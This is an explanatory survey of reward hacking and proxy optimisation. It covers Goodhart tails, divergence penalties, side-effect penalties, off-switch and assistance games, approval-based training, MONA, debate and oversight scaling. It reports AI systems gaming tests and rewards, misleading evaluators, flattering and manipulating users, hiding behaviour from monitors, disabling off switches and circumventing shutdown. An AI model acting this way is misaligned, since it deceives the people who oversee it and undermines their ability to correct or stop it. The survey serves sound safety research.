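In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies whose errors have no upper limit. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, e^(−at), as t grows. They prove that if the baseline's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the baseline in KL divergence.

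To build such a policy, copy the baseline almost all the time, but raise the chance of a score above t to c/t. These rare outputs add roughly c or more to the average score, at a cost of about

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(U > t) ] nats.

If c = 10 and the tail follows a power law, P(U > t) = 1/t³, gaining the extra 10 points requires a divergence from the baseline of 0.16 nats when t is 1,000 and only 0.0025 nats when t is 100,000. With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e^(−t), it requires about 10 nats in both cases, so looking for rarer and more extreme scores does not reduce the divergence.

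A policy this close to the baseline hardly changes V, provided V itself is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy score is enormous but V is no better than before. The optimisation is wasted, though the result is not necessarily a disaster.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, training is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence near a fixed target. Once the average score is large, a system limited to a certain number of nats can raise it more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. The problem is not limited to KL divergence. If designers instead keep only the options that score above a threshold, and the error is heavy-tailed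 and independent of V, the average V of those options falls back to the baseline's as the threshold rises.

Light-tailed, independent error is much less harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that average V then grows without limit as β falls, as long as V has no upper limit. In the formula for the best policy, the factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) · e^(E/β) because U = V + E. When V and E are independent, the second part has no effect on how strongly the policy favours high V. If both follow a standard normal distribution, β = 0.5 raises average V by 2. The policy diverges from the baseline by 4 nats, half of which comes from raising the error.

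Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, a small one based on the Pythia language model and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, and both looked light-tailed. The small model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were roughly normal. So were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a chat model, although its scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best string they found 1 percent of the time would move more than 13 nats from the baseline and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't rule out worse strings among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible ones, and future reward models may behave differently.

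If errors are light-tailed, why did the gold score fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments? Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on V. They show how little dependence it takes with a proxy that is right on average at every value of V. V is normally distributed, and the proxy has normal errors when V is between −1 and 1 and none otherwise. At high thresholds, nearly all the top scores come from the noisy range, so V can't rise far. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because within the noisy range a higher V makes a high score more likely.)

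Dependence between the error and V can reverse the usual preference for lighter tails. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case where large power-law errors tend to accompany small values of V. Selecting for a high U then drives average V towards zero, its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but the cap can itself be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

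### Why correlation isn't enough

Designers often defend a proxy by pointing out that it correlates with the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows how little this can guarantee. A correlation of ρ corresponds to a ratio between the standard deviations of the error and of V of

ε = √(1/ρ² − 1).

When errors follow a power law, selection can become counterproductive if designers keep too small a fraction of the options. The threshold is about half of the options at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14 percent at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

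These figures come from a model where V is spread evenly over a limited range and are not a general rule. In another of the paper's examples, V follows a power law, as the error does, but with a thinner tail. There ε was 1 in 256, but the decline began only at around the top one in four million.

The paper also simulates a service that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimates this shift but is otherwise correct. Across 100,000 randomly drawn recommendation algorithms, proxy scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986.

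### A penalty based on correlation

Correlation can still be useful if designers also limit how far the policy departs from a trusted baseline. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call U an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with V across the situations the baseline policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for U achieves a lower V than the baseline. Their definition is more forgiving than Skalse and colleagues' because U and V may disagree by any amount in situations the baseline rarely reaches.

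For any policy that does only things the baseline sometimes does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(gain in V) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in U) / σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where σ_V and σ_U are standard deviations under the baseline. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², compares the two policies' visit counts. It is the average, under the new policy, of

(how often the new policy visits x) / (how often the baseline visits x) − 1.

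Designers can't measure the left-hand side, but they can try to raise the right-hand side by maximising average U − λ√χ², where λ = σ_U · √(1 − r²). If the expression in brackets is positive, V must have improved.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours a plan that the baseline rarely chooses. If the baseline chooses a flawed plan once in 1,000 times, a system that always chooses it has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the baseline and a chi-squared divergence of 999.

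In the original version of the 1,000-plan example, where the flawed plan scores 20, U and V have a correlation of 0.53 and the recommended λ is about 2.5. The best policy gives zero probability to plans that score below about 2.6 and weights the rest by how far they exceed that threshold. It selects the flawed plan 0.6 percent of the time and averages a V of about 6.9. No KL penalty achieves an average V above 5.4.

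But designers have to know the correlation. If they estimated it from a sample that missed the flawed plan, they would set λ to zero, and the system would pick that plan every time. If the flawed plan scored 200, the true correlation would be −0.4 and the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Actions and the situations they lead to

The usual KL penalty compares what two policies would do in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues compare visit counts instead, because small differences in action can add up. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the baseline in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower bound on V in general. For a chatbot that gives a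 single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

They tested five tasks. Besides diabetes care, these included:

- Traffic control, with average speed as the proxy. Without a penalty, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway could flow freely.
- Pandemic restrictions, with a proxy that omitted their political cost.
- A chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of V.
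- A small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. It could also stand in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visit counts | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
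| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, every system did much worse than its baseline. The chi-squared penalty on visit counts prevented this in all five tasks and led to a large improvement in diabetes care. In the pandemic task, the penalty achieved little of the possible gain, and a KL penalty on the situations visited did slightly better, at −10.2. The chatbot results for the two penalties are too close to show which is better. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the chatbot on V because the larger reward model could also be hacked.

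The figures are for the penalty strength that scored best on V among those Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Designers who can't measure V would have to choose the strength another way, although the chi-squared penalty on visit counts also worked over a wider range of strengths.

### Preparing for the worst true objective

Many different true objectives have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They solve for the worst case exactly. With U rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the baseline, the policy maximises

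r · (average U) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (average U)²).

The main change from Laidlaw and colleagues' objective is the subtraction inside the last square root. It removes the penalty from a policy that adjusts each option's probability in proportion to its proxy score. Such a policy can't do harm if the correlation is right, because V rises by exactly r standard deviations for each standard deviation rise in U.

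In the 1,000-plan example, if a policy of this kind raises U by half a standard deviation, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees an average V of about 5.5. Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees about 6.05, which is what the policy achieves.

Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved higher worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five environments they tested. This result is less impressive because their method optimises worst-case reward. They also report higher and more consistent average rewards across a wide range of correlations. In a second version, they assume that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features. This lets people see which features the worst case depends on, but someone has to supply the right features.

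Both methods' guarantees cover only policies that avoid actions the baseline never takes. The correlation places no limit on V for those actions, so the worst case is unboundedly bad.

### When the baseline is only an imitation

A penalty for leaving the baseline is only as good as the baseline. Designers usually trust a person, or people in general, but the baseline is a model trained to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to this model and still do things the person never would.

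Suppose a person would never send a certain email, but the imitator sends it once in 1,000 times because it has too little evidence to rule it out. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes sends an email that the person has zero probability of sending.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an ideal imitator, which considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Each model has a twin that makes the same predictions until a particular event first happens, and then switches to maximising the proxy, so data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. The twin's program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the proxy and the search for a high score. If that takes 30 extra bits, a system can switch to near-maximal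 optimisation after the event and its total divergence from the imitator will stay within about 21 nats, however long it continues. Cohen and Hutter used a similar twin to make an agent cautious, but here the twins make the penalty less effective.

More training data hardly helps. It makes events that have never happened harder to describe, but the length of the shortest description of any such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

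This imitator is an idealisation, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's part and also served as the baseline for the teacher. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its blank replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns. Staying silent after that used almost none, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more blank replies. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards silence with moderate success.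 When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it favoured the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time, and over the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time.

A policy can adopt behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the baseline while diverging from the baseline by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The experiment supports their claim that an optimiser can exploit simple behaviour an imitator hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't test their claim that strategies for near-maximal reward are simple.

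Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 30, 20 and 0 percent, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, keeping the system's KL divergence from this imitator within a limit guarantees that its divergence from the person is within the same limit. Nobody knows how to build a practical version, and a system that avoids everything a person might never do will also miss some good ideas.

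Developers who want more improvement sometimes loosen the penalty. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train image generators and apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10 percent of images that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do. They also periodically replace the baseline with a recent copy of the system. They report less reward hacking without slower learning. But replacing the baseline weakens the restriction, since many small changes can add up to a large departure from the original system. Like an ensemble, the method also misses errors that all the reward models share.

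### Penalising side effects

All the penalties so far compare policies. Another approach compares states of the world and penalises an agent for changes that its task didn't require. If this worked, designers wouldn't have to list everything they cared about.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure what an agent's actions have put out of reach. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it can never get there. The *relative reachability* penalty is

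(1/N) · Σ max( R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0 ),

where c is the current state, b is a comparison state such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and the sum runs over all N states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to b, would be the same in both cases.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. The agent can't completely undo a push in either direction, but pushing the box into a corner rules out more future states. Relative reachability led the agent to avoid the corner, while the simpler penalty did not.

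*Attainable utility preservation* looks at what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and subtract

λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

from its reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most it could earn under the i-th auxiliary reward after taking action a in state s. The idea is that damage which interferes with many goals will probably interfere with the right one too. The auxiliary rewards were random and contained no information about what people wanted, yet as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in the grids. That is a striking result, although goals may overlap less in a large, varied environment than on a small grid.

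### Loopholes in the comparison

Both penalties depend on what the agent compares the world with, and each natural choice creates a loophole.

If a penalty measures change from the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with either penalty took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been irreversible.

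An agent penalised for departing from what would have happened had it never acted may undo its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an unbroken vase counted as a side effect. Many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Comparing each action with doing nothing for a single step avoids both problems, but it can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch on the first step incurs a penalty of only 1 before scaling, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the second. Comparing this action with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at their settings. Their basic agent failed this test. Simulating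 several steps ahead can reveal the delayed effect, but the agent needs a good model of its environment.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing at any point. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and the penalty was meant to work for any task.

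Designers also have to decide whether to penalise gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests against a baseline of never acting, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. But the stricter rule also discourages useful changes. In Turner and colleagues' grids, a penalty weight λ above 1 stopped the agent from ever finishing its task, because finishing ended the episode and removed all its other abilities.

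### Side effects of language-model agents

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible outside very small environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from other models or simple checks. The method raises the penalty weight λ after a harmful action and lowers it after safe ones, so someone or something must recognise harm when it occurs.

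*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a more direct penalty on agents that do favours for one another. Some of the requested favours were traps that would harm an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced its rate in the trap cases from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of requests instead of 77.5 percent. The researchers had already identified the harm they penalised, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can avoid side effects that nobody thought to specify.

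## Keeping humans able to correct the objective

Designers set limits and penalties before a system starts work, when they can't foresee every situation it will encounter. People could instead correct the objective while the system operates, but only if the system doesn't prevent them. A system that maximises a fixed proxy usually has an incentive to resist correction, because it will score lower on that proxy if someone switches it off or changes its objective.

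### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, two players, a person and a system, act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, called θ, which only the person knows. The system starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. It treats everything the person does as evidence about θ, including reaching for the off switch, whereas inverse reward design learns from a written reward.

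The system's payoff is therefore the true objective, V, rather than a rating or a written score. It would gain nothing by fooling the person into approving bad work, and it has a reason to ask when it is unsure. Both advantages depend on a model of how the person's behaviour relates to θ. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish that model, so designers have to supply part of it.

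### The off-switch game in numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very simple assistance game. A system is considering an action whose value V it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the system off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In the first row below, Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. In the second, Rob is 90 percent sure she'd like it.

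| Possible values of the booking | Book without asking | Do nothing | Ask Alice and obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 |

In the first row, Alice approves 60 percent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so the expected value of asking is 18. Asking is better because it removes the bad bookings and keeps the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the system is uncertain whether V is positive or negative. The advantage shrinks as the system grows more confident, and in the second row it is only half a point.

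This works only because Alice's answer depends on V. If she approved or refused at random, asking her could never beat the better of booking and doing nothing, so Rob would have no reason to protect the off switch.

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Let G be the expected gain from good bookings and L the expected loss from bad ones, each weighted by its probability. Asking beats booking outright only if

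ε < L / (G + L).

In the first row, G is 18 and L is 8, so Rob asks as long as Alice errs less than 31 percent of the time. In the second row, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit falls to 1.2 percent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² · s − |μ| · P(correction).

Here s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with V, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the system's best guess. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

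Designers can't just make σ very large, because a system that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants gets less done for the person, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Neth's objections

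Neth argues that the theorem assumes too much about both players. Rob must value information, which it will if it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers might prefer a system that gives extra weight to bad outcomes or that doesn't assign precise probabilities, and such systems sometimes prefer not to learn. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic system should assign some probability to updating incorrectly.

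The more damaging objection is that Alice's answers may be misleading, because she might lie, deceive herself, or be misheard. An error rate of 2 percent is enough to stop the confident Rob from deferring, and at any rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob would do the same. Rob might still listen, since hearing an answer does no harm, but at 2 percent Rob would book the hotel even after hearing a refusal.

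One reply is that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with an approval probability of 1/(1 + e^(−V/β)), where V is the hotel's value to Alice and a larger β means more errors. Alice then often answers wrongly when the hotel is worth about nothing to her, but rarely when it is worth 50. The confident Rob keeps deferring until her error rate reaches about 8 percent, rather than 1.2 percent. This makes the guarantee less fragile, but it doesn't help with lies or self-deception, which may be most common when the stakes are high.

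Another reply is that a good assistant shouldn't always obey. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Milli and colleagues showed that when people make mistakes, a system that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. Neth accepts that Rob may be acting rationally, but points out that this is reassuring only if Rob's prior is reasonable. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a reward function correctly, but now they have to specify a prior over reward functions instead. People will want even a confident system to ask before it does something like fixing the climate in a way that permanently turns the sky orange.

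That answer seems right, and the best reply is to stop relying on uncertainty alone. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when people reason imperfectly, a system will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. Because this isn't sufficient, they also rank an instruction to shut down strictly above the task, so that no gain on the task can justify evading the instruction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly ranks deference and keeping the off switch accessible above truthfulness, low impact and the task.

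A strict ranking no longer depends on Rob's confidence about the hotel. But someone still has to define what counts as evading a shutdown, and a strong optimiser would search for actions the definition missed. Taken literally, the ranking also means that the task matters only when two plans are exactly equal in deference. If every useful action slightly changes the chance that a shutdown fails, the system may do nothing useful.

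Current language models already show the need for some such priority. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### When the system knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a system may avoid the off switch even when the person is perfectly rational.

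In one example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant asks only about modern code and runs old code on its own, the average rises to 1.75. In the best joint strategy, therefore, the assistant sometimes runs code without asking.

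That isn't harmful here, because the person does better on average, but it means a system can have a good reason to act alone. Acting alone is therefore harder to treat as a warning sign. The obvious remedy is to have the assistant tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the system can communicate everything it observes, it can always defer without loss. But limited communication can make the system defer less, and so can giving the person more information.

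The original result has a further gap, because it treats the off switch as the system's only source of information about V. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a system with other sources might disable the switch, learn about V from those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Assistance games at scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny environments with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain one point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

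A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next moves. A separate search procedure, adapted from the Go program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. Simulated builders that only maximised reward worked much faster than people and predicted human actions badly. The best model of a human builder combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions.

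With that model, the assistant built about 26 percent of each house, and the number of actions the simulated person took fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3 percent. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when it built walls too high and, after the person removed one extra block, removed the others.

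This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved with a vast number of possible goals. We can learn much less from it about specification gaming, because every goal was a definite arrangement of blocks, the person knew the goal exactly, and the reward in training was the true one. The system never had to handle a V outside its list of possibilities. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, because that method is hard to apply to a game with two players.

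To help the standard method learn, they tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They point out a small flaw in this reward, since the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building.

Moving from blocks to language requires a different list of goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes possible goals in ordinary sentences, so people can read the system's guesses about what they want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for communication from the reward, so the agent should ask only when an answer is worth the user's time. In its experiments, a language model plays the user, so an agent trained this way would learn how people reveal their wishes from another model's imitation of them.

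### Learning the objective during operation

Marklund and colleagues' bound on how much information a safe objective needs applies when the designer fixes the objective before the system learns about its environment. They suggest that learning preferences during operation would reduce this burden. The designer can react to what the system does, and the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and gather evidence about people's wishes from the environment.

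Asking the designer about outcomes can require far less information than fixing the objective in advance. Suppose that each outcome is independently safe or unsafe, that 1 percent are safe and that one in a million is attainable. By the earlier formula, a fixed objective that leads to a safe outcome half the time needs at least 2.3 million bits. A system that first works out which outcomes are attainable could describe them to the designer one at a time, ask whether each is safe, and stop at the first safe one. It would find one within 69 yes-or-no questions about half the time.

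This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the answers depend on an environment that the designer of a fixed objective hasn't seen. But it requires the system to ask before it acts, or at least before it does anything irreversible. The system also has to describe outcomes honestly and completely, and the person has to judge those descriptions correctly. The person needs time to answer, which is harder to provide as the system works faster. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual learning would avert a catastrophe.

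The requirement for correct judgement is the most demanding of these. If the person mistakenly approves even 1 percent of unsafe outcomes, the first outcome they approve in the example will be unsafe about half the time, because unsafe outcomes are 99 times as common as safe ones.

### Human approval as a proxy

In an ideal assistance game, the system treats approval as evidence about V. In practice, developers usually train a system to obtain approval, which makes approval the proxy, U. This proxy fails whenever work looks good to the evaluator but isn't.

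In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues analysed training with evaluators who see only part of what happened and judge it by what they believe about the rest. Such training favours the policy whose work the evaluators believe is most valuable. Lang and colleagues proved that if this policy is worse than the best one, it makes people overestimate its work more often than the best one would, spends too much effort on looking good, or both. An agent that installs software might do the first by leaving failures out of its log, and the second by producing a detailed log that nobody needed. Designers who know exactly what the evaluators saw and believed can sometimes correct for this, but in other cases the judgements don't contain enough information.

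*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from 2024, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, showed the effect with real people. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge answers about a long text or solutions to programming problems. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, training on human feedback made them better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

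Both results are fairly old, and Wen and colleagues' models were much weaker than current ones. Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to hurried evaluators. Emmons and colleagues, cited by Garber and colleagues, found that even in an assistance game, a system may have a reason to interfere with what the person observes. Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate the most susceptible users, even when these made up only 2 percent of the total, while behaving well with everyone else. An average approval score or a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

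In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed the changes had weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. Models can also learn to hide behaviour from the people and programs that monitor them.

### How reliable must a reviewer be?

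In the 1,000-plan example, suppose a person reviews the plan with the highest proxy score before the system carries it out. If the reviewer rejects it, the system moves on to the next plan, which is worth 10. If the reviewer catches the flaw with probability c, the average V is

10c − 100(1 − c) = 110c − 100.

This exceeds the baseline's 4.9 only if c is at least 95.4 percent. With a reviewer who catches the flaw nine times in ten, the average is −1, which is worse than picking a plan at random without review.

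The result also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the system simply shuts down, V is 0 whenever the reviewer succeeds, so even a perfect reviewer leaves people worse off than the baseline. An off switch prevents the harm, but people also need a way to get a better plan.

Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 plans are flawed and all 50 score higher than every sound plan. The reviewer works down the list and misses each flaw 5 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one flawed plan gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Picking at random is also worse now, with an average V of about −0.25. Even so, maximising beats picking at random only if the reviewer misses fewer than one flaw in 500.

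A cautious reviewer can do better in this example, because if they reject a sound plan, the next one is worth only 0.01 less. So the reviewer should reject a plan on the slightest doubt, which ought to reduce the number of misses. This wouldn't work where good plans are rare or delay does serious harm.

These calculations treat the miss rate as fixed, but training on the reviewer's approval can raise it. V averages 5.6 when the reviewer misses the single flaw 4 percent of the time. If training raised that rate by 18 percentage points, to 22 percent, as large an increase as Wen and colleagues' study found for programs, the average would fall to about −14.

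### Approving one step at a time

*MONA*, a 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to keep approval reliable by changing what the system learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action earns credit for every reward that follows it. The system can therefore learn a strategy that spans many steps and that no person would understand from looking at any one of them. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives each action credit only for

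immediate reward + the overseer's approval of that action.

The overseer approves actions that seem likely to turn out well. The system isn't rewarded for the actual outcomes, so training doesn't favour a step just because it sets up a later exploit.

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model wrote software tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, because its programs were more likely to pass them. Under MONA, the model's reward for writing a test did not depend on whether the program later passed, and the overseer had no reason to approve an easy test. The model kept writing useful tests, and its programs were more often correct.

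MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit into a single step, so training will still favour an answer that fools the overseer. The method also limits the system to strategies whose steps a person can recognise as promising, so it may miss good ideas that look odd at first. Overseers also have to judge each step before seeing its result. If they approve whatever worked, the incentive for multi-step exploits comes back.

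### Debate

Reviewers may also do better with help. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. This should help if exposing a lie is easier than defending one. If one system argued for the flawed plan, the other would earn its reward by pointing out the flaw, and the reviewer would only have to check that objection.

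Early results were encouraging when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 percent and that of model judges from 48 to 76 percent. Even 88 percent would fall short of the 95.4 percent needed in the 1,000-plan example. The debaters could also quote the story, with a tool that confirmed the quotations were real, but many disputes have no such source of agreed facts.

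A dishonest debater may split a false claim into so many plausible steps that nobody can find the bad one in a reasonable time. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The proof requires arguments to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. It therefore doesn't cover an argument that depends on every one of a thousand steps.

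*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system grows. It treats oversight as a contest and gives each side an Elo rating, as in chess. A 400-point lead means winning about ten times in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured how models' ratings in four oversight games rose with their general ability. They then estimated how often people could control a system 400 points above the models they trust, if each trusted model first helped to oversee a slightly stronger one.

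| Oversight game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden opponent through conversation) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

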